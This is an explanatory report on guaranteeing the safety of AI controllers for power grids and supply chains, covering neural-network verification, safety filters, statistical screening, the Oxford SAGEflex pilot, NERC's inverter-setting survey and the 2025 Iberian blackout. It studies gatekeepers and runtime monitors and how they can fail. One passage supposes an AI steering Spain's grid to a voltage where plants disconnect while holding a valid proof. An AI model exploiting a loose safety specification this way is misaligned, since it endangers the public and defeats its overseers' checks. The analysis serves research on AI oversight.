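| Buses | Units per hidden layer | Verifier's time limit | Proven ceiling, ordinary training | Proven ceiling, training with the ceiling | Worst case in 5,000 tests, training with the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 100 | 100 s | 3.44 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| 118 | 100 | 100 s | 1.32 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
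| 300 | 150 | 300 s | 2.73 | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| 793 | 250 | 300 s | 53.0 | 0.35 | 0.05 |

The improvement is large and required relatively little extra training time, about 28 hours instead of 20 for the 793-bus network. But Giraud and colleagues use "verified" to mean that they computed a valid ceiling on violations, which is different from proving that the limits hold. For the largest grid, the true worst case lies between the 0.05 violation found in testing and the proven ceiling of 0.35. A voltage 0.35 below a floor of 0.95 would be 0.60, which no operator could accept. Giraud and colleagues acknowledge that the ceiling might have to come down further before widespread use.

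Some of the ceilings did reach zero. On the 57-bus grid, they proved that the voltage network never overloads a line. They also tested "power" networks, which predict only generator settings, and proved that on the 118-bus grid these never set a generator's voltage outside its limits. The gatekeeper design needs guarantees of this kind, though each of these covers only one kind of limit on one fairly small grid.

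Even a ceiling of zero would leave a problem with the voltage networks, because the voltages they predict imply a demand at each bus that may differ from the customers' actual demand. On the 793-bus grid, the implied demand at individual loads matched the real one only to about 85 per cent on average for active power and 72 per cent for reactive power. The proof therefore applies to a grid with somewhat different demand from the real one. The ceilings for generator output were high as well. An operator can clamp each generator to its permitted range, as Giraud and colleagues suggest, but this changes the voltages, so the clamped system would need its own proof.

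The power networks avoid the mismatch because a conventional program solves the power-flow equations after they run. But this program works by repeated approximation, which the verifier cannot analyze, so the proof covers only the generators. In testing, the power networks for the three larger grids overloaded some lines.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a power-flow benchmark for verifying networks of this kind. It has nine networks with between 4,000 and 680,000 parameters, and 69 problems with a total time budget of 11.5 hours, or ten minutes per problem on average. The task in each problem is to determine whether a small change in the loads could push one type of violation (power balance, line flow, generator output or voltage) above a tolerance. The designers attach the AC equations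 to the end of the network as extra layers, so that the verifier can handle the network and the physics together. They concede that the changes in load do not exactly match physical laws, so a solved problem is stronger evidence about the verifier than about any grid.

The competition also shows how much trust goes into the verifier. If a tool finds a violation, the organisers can check it by running the network on the offending input. If a tool reports that no violation exists, they have no such input to test, and a false report may be discovered only when a rival finds a counterexample. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 wrote most of the second-place tool, vibecheck, over two months under the direction of researchers at Stony Brook University. That is encouraging for anyone who hopes that AI will make proofs easier to produce, but it is also a reason to insist, as Dalrymple and colleagues propose,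 that the tool supply a proof that a small, trusted program can check. Ladner and colleagues add that many verifiers reason about exact numbers, while a computer running the network rounds them, so a result very close to a limit can change with the software that runs the network.

Searching for bad cases is also useful, though it is not a proof. In California and elsewhere, power companies sometimes switch off lines to avoid starting wildfires, and must weigh the fire risk against the customers who lose power. Chevalier, Starkenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Maximal Load Shedding Verification for Neural Network Models of AC Line Switching*, trained networks of up to 9.64 million parameters to make this choice, because finding the best one takes more than 15 hours on a grid of 118 buses. They then pitted an attacker, which picks the loads and fire risks that lead the network to switch off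 the most damaging lines, against a defender, which adjusts the generators to keep as many customers supplied as possible.

Chevalier and colleagues simplify the physics in the defender's favour, so the real loss of supply is at least as large as the one their method finds. The method found worse cases than random sampling every time, but its search is only local and may miss something worse. The result is therefore a lower bound on the worst case. A bad result is enough for an operator to reject the network, but a good result guarantees nothing, because a guarantee requires an upper bound. Settling for a lower bound also lets Chevalier and colleagues handle much larger networks than Giraud and colleagues do.

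### Checking each action before it takes effect

A gatekeeper only has to check one proposed action against the loads that are possible until the next check. This is a much smaller task than proving something about every load that might ever occur, and the results of Giraud and colleagues suggest it is more promising. When they narrowed the range of loads towards a single point, nearly all the ceilings for the power networks fell to almost zero. Solving the power-flow equations after each answer was also practical, since the neural network and the solver together were still 40 to 140 times faster than conventional optimisation.

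Solving one case tests only one load pattern. A proof would need a region guaranteed to contain the solution for every load in the range, and Giraud and colleagues leave such enclosures to future work. The battery example is easy because the highest load is obviously the worst. On a network with many loops and generators, the worst case may be a combination of intermediate loads.

Many researchers build the check as a filter that corrects unsafe actions instead of refusing them. If the AI proposes charging the battery at 0.3 and the limit is 0.2, the filter passes on 0.2. In general, the filter picks the permitted action closest to the proposed one, which is called a projection onto the safe set. In *Optimization Learning*, Van Hentenryck (2025) builds a similar correction into the neural network itself. A final layer repairs or completes the network's answer so that it satisfies the constraints,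 for example by raising the output of some generators until supply equals demand.

The method of Ajeyemi and colleagues moves towards a cheaper operating point in small steps. At each step, it solves a small optimisation problem to find the direction that saves the most money, under the rule that the closer a voltage is to its limit, the more slowly the step may push it there, and at the limit it may not push at all. A system that starts inside the limits then stays inside them. Solving this problem repeatedly takes time, so Ajeyemi and colleagues train a neural network to imitate it and prove a bound on the violations that the imitation can cause. An operator can then tighten the limits by that amount. In the battery example, if the bound were 0.005, the operator would aim for a floor of 0.955, and the simple formula would let the battery charge at 0.1 instead of 0.2.

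Another advantage of this method is that it can use measured voltages instead of calculated ones. If R were really 0.06, the meter in the street would show a lower voltage than the model predicts, and the controller would slow the charging. This feedback makes a wrong model much less dangerous, provided the meter works and the steps are small enough for the controller to react in time. Ajeyemi and colleagues tested the method in simulation on a 93-node distribution network, where it kept voltages within limits during periods of high renewable output.

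Some filters don't use the grid's well-understood physics, which is the main advantage of this domain. Mylonas and colleagues want households and battery owners to coordinate among themselves without involving the network company, so they assume that the details of the cables are unknown. They fit a linear model that predicts voltages from past measurements, and project the AI's actions onto the set where the predicted voltages are acceptable. This is practical, and the model can adapt as the network changes. But it ensures only that the predicted voltages stay within limits, and the laws of Ohm and Kirchhoff don't bound the fitted model's error under conditions absent from its data. Nguyen and Choi (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Safety Filter for Learning-Based Control in Active Distribution Systems*, keep the physical model and allow for uncertainty in it. Their filter changes each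 action as little as possible while keeping the grid within limits with a stated probability, and they tested it on networks of 33 and 123 buses.

Safety filters also cost money. *GridAnchor* (2026) compares several ways of guarding AI agents that operate a grid and sometimes act on false information. With no guard, 0.07 per cent of the voltage readings in the simulation were outside their limits. A safety filter reduced this to zero on the test days, but unused energy rose from 30.1 to 50.0 megawatt-hours and the cost rose 17 per cent, from about €45,000 to €52,600. A simpler guard that looked for inconsistent measurements reduced the violations to 0.0002 per cent and added almost nothing to the cost. An operator might well prefer the simpler guard, unless the remaining violations would cause a blackout.

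### Statistical screening and training penalties

Operators routinely check that the grid would survive the loss of any single line or generator, a requirement called the N-1 rule. A large grid has thousands of such cases, and far more combinations of two or more failures. A fast learned model can pick out the cases that look dangerous and skip the rest, but the operator needs to know how often it skips a dangerous one.

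Conformal prediction, a statistical method, can provide such a figure for any model, however opaque. If the model's error was below 4 megawatts in 950 of 1,000 past cases, the error in the next case will also be below 4 megawatts with a probability of about 95 per cent. *Trustworthiness Layer for Foundation Models in Power Systems* (Alcántara and Chatzivasileiadis, 2026) adds error bounds of this kind to GridFM, an openly available model trained on grid data. An operator who screens for multiple failures can then err on the side of caution.

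The theorem behind the method requires the new case to be exchangeable with the old ones, which roughly means it could just as well have been one of them. The method relies on this assumption instead of a world model, and the assumption is most doubtful in a storm or after a new solar farm opens. In *GridAnchor*, an alarm designed to have a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent had a rate of 5.07 per cent under normal conditions. The false-alarm rate for correct information rose to 16.74 per cent when other information arriving at the same moment was false. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (2026), which proposes a statistical certificate for skipping cases, lists methods that restore the promised rate in the long run by continually adjusting their thresholds. But a long-run rate still allows errors to cluster, perhaps when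 several lines are already out of service.

The promised rates are also much weaker than the limits in a safety specification. If an AI makes a decision every 15 minutes and 1 per cent are unsafe, it makes about one unsafe decision a day. Statistical screening is a sensible way to decide where to spend computing time on exact checks, but it is a poor substitute for them.

Training penalties give an even weaker guarantee. The developer trains the AI to minimise its cost plus λ times the size of its violations, and raises λ for as long as violations persist. After training, nothing checks the AI's actions before they reach the grid. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Active Distribution System* uses this approach to keep voltage within limits while charging electric cars. Mylonas and colleagues object that methods of this type satisfy the limits only on average, so a controller can still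 break them at times.

### The Oxford pilot

The University of Oxford's *SAGEflex* project, which ran from February 2025 to May 2026, studied how to coordinate electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries in homes, which together could do the work of several large power plants. Controlling millions of devices centrally would take too much computing and communication. AI agents that learn to cooperate could avoid this, but they lack safety guarantees, which according to the project team has kept the industry from adopting them. The team, led by the engineer Thomas Morstyn, planned a set of test problems of increasing size and a software platform for training the agents. They also meant to make the platform work with ARIA's gatekeeper and to find out what a gatekeeper would need to do for this application.

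Two members of the team, Morstyn and Yihong Zhou, have also attempted the coordination part. In *GradMAP* (April 2026), Zhou, Zeng and Morstyn trained 1,000 agents on a simulated network with 123 buses. Each agent controls one battery, heat pump or small generator, and decides every 15 minutes how much power that device should use or supply. The agents do not communicate with each other, and each has its own neural network with just 16 hidden units. An agent receives only local information, such as the price, the outdoor temperature and the voltage at its own connection.

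The training method uses the power-flow equations directly. The program simulates a day, solves the equations for the voltages, and calculates how a small change in each device's power would change the worst violation. This calculation takes a lot of computation, so the program uses each result for up to 80 updates of the networks. A penalty keeps the networks' outputs from moving too far from the point where the result was accurate. Training took 15 minutes on one workstation graphics card, and the method reached a given cost three to five times as fast as the closest competitor.

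GradMAP trains the agents with penalties for breaking the grid's limits and then measures how often and how badly they break them, which does not prove that the agents are safe. On one test day, agents trained without the voltage penalty pushed the voltage as much as 0.0362 above its ceiling of 1.05. Agents trained with the penalty still exceeded the ceiling by up to 0.0095, and the day's cost rose from $4,452 to $4,724. Over a month of test days, the agents' costs were about 12 per cent below those of a naive baseline in which batteries sit idle and generators always run at full power. That comparison shows that the agents learned something useful, but not how they would perform against the methods that network companies use today.

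ARIA's share of the credit for the result is also uncertain. The University of Oxford says ARIA's programme motivated SAGEflex but does not name the agency as the project's funder. The dates fit ARIA's plan for pilots of 12 to 15 months, and shared authors connect the paper to the project, but a funding link between ARIA and GradMAP is unconfirmed.

Adding a guarantee to such a system would be difficult. The 1,000 networks have 16,000 hidden units in total, over 20 times as many as the largest network that Giraud and colleagues verified, and a proof would have to follow the batteries' charge through all 96 decisions of a day. A filter on each device would be simpler, but because the devices cannot communicate, each would need a fixed share of the available capacity. If the street in the earlier example had two batteries, each could charge at no more than 0.1, even while the other was full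 and idle. With 1,000 devices, most of the capacity might go unused. The devices could share capacity as needed if they exchanged messages or used a central gatekeeper, but then the operator would have to build the communication system that the agents were supposed to make unnecessary.

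## When grid models were wrong in North America and Iberia

The physics of power grids is settled, but a grid model also contains thousands of details about individual machines, such as the voltage at which a plant disconnects and how it reacts when the frequency drops. A safety proof depends on these details as much as on Ohm's law. Investigators in North America and Europe have checked some of them against real equipment, after grids on both continents behaved in ways their operators had not expected.

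### Software settings at North American plants

Engineers call solar farms, batteries and most modern wind farms inverter-based resources because they connect to the grid through inverters. Their reaction to a disturbance therefore depends on software settings, which the owner can change and a firmware update can change by accident.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC, 2025), the continent's regulator for grid reliability, analysed ten large disturbances since 2016 in which inverter-based plants unexpectedly cut their output. The losses totalled nearly 15,000 MW, and the average loss was comparable to the output of a large nuclear reactor. NERC's alert to the industry the following month, *Essential Actions to Industry Inverter-Based Resource Performance and Modeling* (2025), added that planning studies had not predicted these events and that NERC's own studies could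 not reproduce them. The failure to reproduce them is more worrying, because engineers who simulate a past disturbance already know what result they should get.

NERC also asked plant owners what settings their equipment was using. For 150 plants, it compared the answers with the owners' model files and with the interconnection-wide model, which planners use to simulate a whole synchronised grid. The table shows how often they matched.

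| Setting | Field setting matches owner's model file | Field setting matches interconnection-wide model |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency response on or off | 87% | 87% |
| Droop gain when frequency is high | 40% | 30% |
| Droop gain when frequency is low | 41% | 46% |
| Deadband below 60 Hz | 42% | 35% |
| Deadband above 60 Hz | 40% | 33% |
| Voltage at which low-voltage ride-through begins | 38% | 27% |
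| Voltage at which high-voltage ride-through begins | 52% | 37% |

The model was therefore usually right about whether a plant would respond to a change in frequency, but usually wrong about how. The deadband is how far the frequency must drift before the plant reacts, and the droop gain is how strongly it reacts beyond that point. Suppose the model gives a 100 MW plant a droop gain of 20, and the frequency rises 0.3 Hz (0.5 per cent of 60 Hz) beyond the deadband. The modelled plant cuts its output by 10 per cent, or 10 MW. If the real gain is 10, the real plant cuts only 5 MW. The ride-through settings determine when a plant switches to a special mode for abnormal voltages, which changes how much current it feeds into the grid.

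These percentages don't show how large the differences were or prove that these settings caused the ten disturbances. Some owners may also have misreported their field settings, since many could not fill in the form without help from manufacturers or consultants. Such errors would still be a problem for anyone writing a proof, because they would mean that the owners don't know how their own plants are set.

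Checking one model against another would not have exposed the problem. For the low-voltage ride-through setting, the owners' model files matched the model values they had entered on NERC's form 93 per cent of the time, but only 38 per cent of the files matched the equipment.

Errors in these settings make little difference to a gatekeeper's proof about slow, steady-state dispatch, but they matter a great deal if the safety specification requires the grid to survive the sudden loss of a power station. An AI might propose switching off a gas plant because batteries would make up for any sudden shortfall. The verifier would add up the modelled battery responses and find that the frequency stays within limits. If many of the batteries have a wider deadband than the model assumes, they will start to help later than the proof requires.

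### How the Iberian grid collapsed

On 28 April 2025, a blackout across all of mainland Spain and Portugal left more than 50 million people without electricity for up to 16 hours. It was the first European blackout in which excessive voltage set off a cascade of disconnections. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, set up an expert panel to investigate, and the panel published its *Final Report on the Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* in March 2026.

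The trouble began with two oscillations, at 12:03 and 12:19, in which power swung back and forth across the grid several times a minute or faster. Spanish and French operators damped the swings by reconnecting power lines and reducing Spain's exports, but both measures also raised the voltage. A long high-voltage line produces reactive power, which raises voltage, and it consumes less of that power when it carries little current.

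ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* and a briefing on the panel's findings give this sequence of events.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltages begin to rise; large renewable plants start cutting their output, by about 500 MW in total |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, removing 355 MW of generation |
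| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect, removing 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco have all disconnected |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France stops carrying power |

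Each disconnection made the next more likely. The plants had been absorbing reactive power, which lowers the voltage nearby, as the reactive load did in the example of the street with a battery. When a plant disconnected, it stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose at neighbouring plants and their protective relays disconnected them too. The Granada plant alone had been absorbing 165 megavars of reactive power.

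The panel found several causes, none of which would have been enough alone. Spanish rules required renewable plants to absorb reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, so when they produced less they also absorbed less, regardless of the voltage. Several conventional generators that should have controlled the voltage met their targets less than 75 per cent of the time. Operators had to switch shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, by hand. At 12:32 they had connected only about 58 per cent of the reactor capacity, partly because they had disconnected some reactors when the voltage dipped during the oscillations. Relays also disconnected many plants at lower voltages than the rules allowed, or without the required delay.

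### The N-1 test that morning

To check that a grid meets the N-1 rule on single failures, an engineer or a program starts with a model of the grid's present state, removes one line or generator, solves the power-flow equations and checks that everything left is within its limits. The engineer or program then restores that line or generator and removes the next.

The trade publication Digital Substation reports in its summary of the panel's findings that the Spanish grid was N-1 secure on the morning of the blackout, according to all the operators' coordination calculations. ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025), a presentation of the panel's earlier factual report, describes one decision that relied on such an assessment. A generator in Andalusia had become unavailable the evening before. Another unit replaced it overnight, but that morning the Spanish operator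 concluded that it did not need a replacement for the rest of the day.

The grid could pass the operator's calculations and still collapse partly because of what those calculations took for granted. The Spanish operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), says that its daily calculations always assume that all generators meet their legal obligations. This assumption is natural for an operator but dangerous in a proof, because generators can fail to meet their obligations. The obligation was also loose. Alalem Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, explain that a conventional generator met it if 9 out of 12 samples in an hour were satisfactory, and that the rules did not specify how fast it had to respond.

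Alalem Albustami and Taha also show why an N-1 calculation could miss the cascade even with compliant generators. The calculation usually checks the voltage on the transmission network after the grid has settled. An overvoltage relay may measure the voltage somewhere else, such as on the far side of a transformer, and can act in less than a second. The Granada transformer disconnected when the voltage on its 400 kV side was 417.9 kV, which is 4.5 per cent above nominal and below even the stricter 420 kV limit used in most of Europe. Suppose that the transformer's setting made the voltage on its other side, as a multiple of nominal, 6 per cent higher. A relay there would measure 1.045 × 1.06, or about 1.11 times the nominal value, and a relay with a threshold of 1.10 would disconnect the plant even though the transmission voltage had stayed within its limit.

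Investigators simulated this event more successfully than NERC simulated the American ones. The panel's simulations were good enough to compare what might have happened under other conditions, and they indicated that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. The UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) quotes the panel's finding that even much more inertia would not have kept Iberia synchronised with the rest of Europe.

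But the grid had too few high-speed sensors for the panel to reconstruct the oscillations fully. Some companies could not supply records of when their generators had disconnected, and an expert writing for Science Media Centre Spain says this may limit the conclusions. The panel recommended that European operators save a common snapshot of their grid models immediately after any major event, so that later simulations start from the same conditions.

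Alalem Albustami and Taha tried to reproduce the mechanism on a synthetic grid with 2,000 buses. Their first set-up imitated the line reconnections, export cuts and falling renewable output that preceded the blackout. In 57 simulations of that set-up and its variants, at most four renewable plants disconnected, and the area never separated from the rest of the grid. To get closer to Iberian conditions, they added more renewable plants at fixed power factor and took conventional generators offline. Both set-ups used the same physics, so whether the grid collapsed depended on what was connected to it and how each machine was set.

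### What a gatekeeper would have approved

Suppose an AI had been running the Spanish grid that day through a gatekeeper, with the operator's models as the world model and Spain's upper voltage limit as the safety specification. When the oscillations begin at 12:03, the AI proposes reconnecting lines and reducing exports, as the human operators did. The verifier calculates that voltages will rise but stay within the limit, so it approves the actions. It would probably approve the state at 12:32 as well, because in the model, the grid could lose the Granada plant, or any other single plant, and settle within its limits.

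The specification would have been almost as big a problem as the model. Spain allowed its 400 kV network to reach 435 kV on occasion, while generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. An AI could therefore have steered the grid to a voltage at which plants were entitled to disconnect, with a valid proof that this was safe. Just before the plants near Badajoz disconnected, the last readings at their substations were 429.9 to 434.0 kV, all within the 435 kV limit.

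The incident scale that European operators use would also have been a poor specification. According to the final report, the voltage in Spain was more than 10 per cent above nominal for 16 seconds, but the scale counts a voltage violation only after 30 seconds. The oscillations did not violate any of its criteria either. Such criteria are reasonable for classifying incidents afterwards, but a specification for an automatic controller has to reflect how quickly the equipment reacts.

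In North America, the errors were in the records of how people had configured equipment. In Spain, some relays had the wrong settings, some generators did not perform as the operator's calculations assumed, and steady-state calculations left out the relays' behaviour. None of this casts doubt on Ohm's law, Kirchhoff's law or the power-flow equations. Fixing wrong physics would need new science, whereas an engineer can find out a relay's threshold by looking at it. Grids therefore still seem to meet ARIA's requirement that a domain be "known in principle", but that requirement is much weaker than it sounds, since a proof needs the facts to be known in practice.

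A single cause can also make many plant records wrong at once. The five largest manufacturers account for 83 per cent of the inverter-based capacity in NERC's survey, and NERC warns owners to make sure that firmware updates do not reset control settings to factory defaults. One faulty update could therefore change the settings at many plants, and a model that allowed only for occasional, unrelated errors would not cover this.

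### Dalrymple's argument from the blackout

Five weeks after the blackout, *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* (Dalrymple, 2025) used it to argue for AI with mathematical guarantees. Dalrymple, who directs ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme, wrote that AI could react to grid problems in milliseconds, but that testing could never cover every combination of events the AI might face.

The article acknowledged that Spanish authorities were still investigating. It reported that experts at the national grid thought the cause probably involved fluctuations in renewable energy and problems with synchronisation. Dalrymple suggested that AI could help by managing storage better and by keeping renewable sources from destabilising the grid's frequency. The panel later found that the main failure was in voltage control, and that the loss of synchronism came near the end of the cascade. An early sign of the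 voltage problem appeared in ENTSO-E's 9 May timeline, reported by Carbon Brief, which mentioned that the voltage had risen as generators disconnected.

One of the article's examples of a safety requirement is never to let the voltage drop below a certain level. Any serious specification would also include an upper limit, but a gatekeeper built in early 2025 to prevent the blackouts people expected at the time would probably have focused on low frequency and low voltage. Spain's engineers knew the grid well, yet its automatic defences were designed mainly for shortages of generation.

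The article is right that nobody had tested the combination of events that occurred, and that testing can't cover every combination. A proof can cover infinitely many, but only if the model contains them, and the Spanish model did not contain this one. Dalrymple states this condition and wants operators to monitor whether it holds, so the argument is sound within that limit. But the blackout is a poor example to support it, because the condition did not hold in Spain.

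Fast automatic control might well have helped. Inverters can adjust their reactive power within tens to hundreds of milliseconds, and UKERC notes that Spain's renewable plants could have supported the voltage if the rules had required it. But such control needs neither AI nor a new kind of proof. ENTSO-E describes the remedies, largely conventional voltage controllers and automatic switches, as already technically feasible.

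### Looser models

Supporters of guaranteed safe AI can reply that the operator's model was not a sound over-approximation. A sound model would have included a range of possible thresholds for each relay, and the verifier would have had to check the worst case. It would not have assumed that a plant stays connected until 435 kV just because the rules require it.

An invented example shows how much the thresholds matter. Three plants are 0.005, 0.010 and 0.015 below the voltages at which they disconnect, measured as fractions of the nominal voltage, and each plant that disconnects raises the voltage at the others by 0.006. If a fourth plant fails, the voltage rises by 0.006 and the first plant disconnects. The total rise is then 0.012, which disconnects the second, and then 0.018, which disconnects the third. But if the first plant's margin is recorded as 0.007, an error of 0.002 (0.8 kV on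 a 400 kV line), the model predicts that all three plants stay connected.

If the verifier is given only a range of 0.003 to 0.009 for the first margin, it has to assume 0.003 and will correctly refuse to approve the state. The computation is not especially hard either. Alalem Albustami and Taha prove that if each disconnection can only push the other plants closer to their thresholds, a program needs at most as many rounds as there are plants to find every plant the cascade might reach.

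The method uses bounds on relay thresholds, transformer settings and measurement errors. In tests on four standard grids and a synthetic one, it flagged every event that caused further disconnections within the relays' reaction time, and never classified a plant as safe that then disconnected in that time. The tests compared it with detailed simulations, not a real grid, and the formal certificates hold for a linearised version of the model.

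If the data on a relay are too poor to show that it has any margin, the method labels the plant "insufficient data" and does not certify the event. That is the right response, but it could be very common. A relay missing from the operator's database gets no label, because the program has no record of it. In Spain, about 525 MW of the 2,500 MW that disappeared before the grid fell out of step involved small generators and unexplained changes in local networks, which operators could barely observe. Rooftop solar systems alone are far too numerous for anyone to check each threshold.

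A model with ranges wide enough to cover all this would have required lower voltages or more generators on standby. The extra expense would have been worthwhile on 28 April. However, ENTSO-E describes wind and solar output that day as typical for spring, so a gatekeeper using this model would probably have imposed the same requirements on many other days when nothing went wrong. Its operator would then be under pressure to narrow the ranges, and the easiest way to do that is to assume once again that plants follow the rules.

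### Monitors and backup controllers

A runtime monitor would have had many warning signs to detect. *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by the American research institute EPRI, describes large and rapid voltage swings throughout the morning and more than a hundred manual switching actions that affected the voltage. It also mentions frequent overvoltage disconnections before that day. Two Spanish power companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, sponsored the review, and both have a stake in how responsibility is divided between generators and the grid operator. But whoever is to blame, a plant that disconnects at a permitted voltage is clear evidence against a model in which it stays connected.

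If the monitor had reacted only when the Granada transformer disconnected, it would have left about 19 seconds before the plants near Badajoz disconnected too, and another three before Iberia began to fall out of step. EPRI notes that control-room security tools typically run every five or ten minutes, and that there is no documentation of which tools the Spanish operator had or how they performed. A monitor running continuously could have detected the discrepancy at once, but 19 seconds is too short for a person to decide which reactors to connect. The panel concluded that only equipment that adjusts reactive power automatically could have limited the voltage that quickly.

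A monitor also needs a backup controller to hand over to. In Spain and Portugal, the backup was a set of automatic schemes that disconnect customers when the frequency falls. These schemes worked as designed but did not stop the collapse. They are meant for a shortage of generation, when cutting demand restores the balance. When the voltage is too high, cutting demand can raise it further, because the lines then carry less current. The schemes in effect relied on their own world model, which did not include a collapse caused by high voltage.

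A gatekeeper's backup must be able to handle the failure that makes the main model wrong. A grid has no equivalent of a driverless car pulling over. Its safest state might be one with more conventional generators running, but gas plants take too long to start once the voltage is climbing. The monitor would therefore have had to react to the morning's swings, hours before anyone knew they would lead to a blackout. Reacting that early would also have meant more false alarms, each of which would have used extra fuel.

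### Better records, or more predictable equipment

The most direct remedy is to check how the equipment is actually set, which is laborious but requires no scientific breakthrough. NERC wants owners to verify that installed equipment matches the models and to track firmware changes, and the European panel wants grid operators to check relay settings.

Even if each plant's record of a given setting has a 99 per cent chance of being correct, and errors are independent, the chance that all 150 plants in a sample the size of NERC's have correct records is only about 22 per cent. A proof that needs every value to be exact would then usually have at least one false premise. Better records are more useful with looser models, which allow a range of values for each setting, because inspection can narrow the range the verifier has to consider without finding the exact value.

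Engineers can also make the equipment easier to model. If renewable plants control the voltage instead of following a fixed ratio, their reactive power no longer drops whenever clouds pass. If Spain keeps its network below 420 kV, as the panel recommends, fewer relays will be close to their thresholds, and small errors in those thresholds will matter less. NERC found that about two thirds of protection settings did not use the inverters' full capability, so many American plants could probably tolerate larger disturbances without new hardware. These changes would also make the grid safer under human operators, and would give a gatekeeper a model that is sound and tight enough to use.

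The recommended changes may not happen. The European panel's recommendations are voluntary. NERC required companies to respond to its May 2025 alert, but it cannot penalise them for ignoring the advice in it. NERC also reported that plant owners were not following its earlier voluntary recommendations.

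## Supply chains and warehouses

Bookkeeping rules describe a supply chain much as power-flow equations describe a grid. Tomorrow's stock equals today's stock plus deliveries minus sales, and a lorry can't carry more than its capacity. A company can also write down its routes and production schedules exactly. Planners have to estimate the rest, including how much customers will buy, how long deliveries will take, which suppliers will fail, and how customers and competitors will react.

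Dei Vilkinsons runs HASH, a software start-up that leads ARIA's supply-chain project. In a post for Ink & Switch, Vilkinsons divides the subject in a similar way. Sites, transport routes, stocks and orders form a network that people can describe formally, while uncertainty enters through demand, lead times (the delay between placing an order and receiving it), equipment failures, quality problems and disruptions. Vilkinsons concludes that supply chains suit guaranteed safe AI very well. Whether they do depends on the guarantee, because stock and order records are enough to prove that the system never promises the same box to two customers, while proving that customers will get their boxes also requires estimates of those uncertainties.

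### How much stock a guarantee needs

Suppose customers buy an average of 100 packs of a medicine from a wholesaler during each lead time, with a standard deviation of 20. The safety specification is that the wholesaler runs out in at most 1 per cent of lead times. If demand is normally distributed, it exceeds its mean by more than 2.33 standard deviations in 1 per cent of lead times, so a stock of about 147 packs is enough.

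If the mean is really 130, perhaps because a competitor has stopped selling the drug, 147 packs is only 0.85 standard deviations above it. The chance of running out is then about 20 per cent, even though the calculation contains no mistake.

The demand might also not be normal. Cantelli's inequality covers every distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

P(demand ≥ μ + kσ) ≤ 1 / (1 + k²)

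For the right-hand side to fall to 1 per cent, k must be about 9.95, which means a stock of about 299 packs. Lowering that figure requires another assumption. If demand is 98 packs in 99 per cent of lead times and 299 in the rest, the mean is 100 and the standard deviation is 20, so a wholesaler who knows only the mean and standard deviation can't rule out this pattern of demand.

The table shows the stock needed under several assumptions, all with a standard deviation of 20.

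| What the wholesaler assumes about demand | Packs needed for a 1% risk | Packs above a mean of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, mean 100 | 147 | 47 |
| Normal, mean anywhere from 100 to 130 | 177 | 77 |
| Any distribution with a single peak, mean 100 | 232 | 132 |
| Any distribution, mean 100 | 299 | 199 |
| Any distribution, mean anywhere from 100 to 130 | 329 | 229 |

Allowing for a wrong mean adds only 30 packs, while giving up the normal distribution adds 152. The second figure grows quickly as the permitted risk falls. For a risk of 0.1 per cent, the normal distribution requires 162 packs and Cantelli's inequality about 732. This is a problem for safety guarantees, which mostly concern rare events. Medicines also expire, so a wholesaler holding seven times its usual sales might have to throw much of the stock away.

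### Robust and distributionally robust optimisation

Companies with many products and sites can't work out each stock level by hand, so they use optimisation programs. In robust optimisation, the planner chooses a set of possible demands, and the program finds the cheapest plan that is guaranteed to work for all of them. The guarantee does not cover demands outside the set.

For example, a warehouse might supply ten shops that normally sell 100 packs each and never more than 180. If all ten could reach their maximum together, the warehouse needs 1,800 packs. If the planner assumes that at most two will, while the others sell no more than 100 each, the warehouse needs only 1,160. The second plan is much cheaper, but the saving comes entirely from an assumption about how the shops' sales vary together.

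Distributionally robust optimisation uses a set of probability distributions instead. The program guarantees that the expected cost, or the chance of a shortage, stays below a given limit for every distribution in the set. The wholesaler's 299 packs is a small example, where the set contains every distribution with mean 100 and standard deviation 20.

In *Distributionally Robust Dynamic Inventory Control*, Leng, Long and colleagues (2026) apply the method to stations where electric-car drivers swap empty batteries for charged ones. They assume that demand never exceeds the station's capacity and that the expected demand in the next period equals the demand just observed. They don't assume a particular distribution, but the program can still find the worst case because some distribution with at most two demand levels is always at least as bad as any other. If the levels are 0 and 300 and the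 mean is 100, demand must be 300 a third of the time.

In numerical experiments, this policy was most competitive when demand varied widely and the station had little historical data. Its advantage shrank when demand was more predictable or the assumption about the mean was less reliable. As with the wholesaler, a plan that is safe for every distribution with a mean of 100 may not be safe when the mean is 130. Leng and colleagues also consider demand that may drift upwards. If the planning period is long enough, the best robust policy can be to fill the station to capacity.

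Calling a plan "robust" means little unless the set is specified. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) gives an inventory example in which a plan made robust for one set is less robust than the ordinary plan when judged by another set. In the same example, making the cost 7.7 per cent less sensitive to errors in the distribution reduced the expected profit by 22 per cent. The paper's remedy is to redesign the system with return contracts, which make it less costly for a shop to order too much.

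The price of protection can also be low. *Probabilistic Modeling versus Robust Optimization* (2026), a tutorial on humanitarian logistics, points out that it depends on the network. An aid agency can spread its shipments over several routes for little extra money if they cost almost the same, but protecting against the loss of the only good route is expensive.

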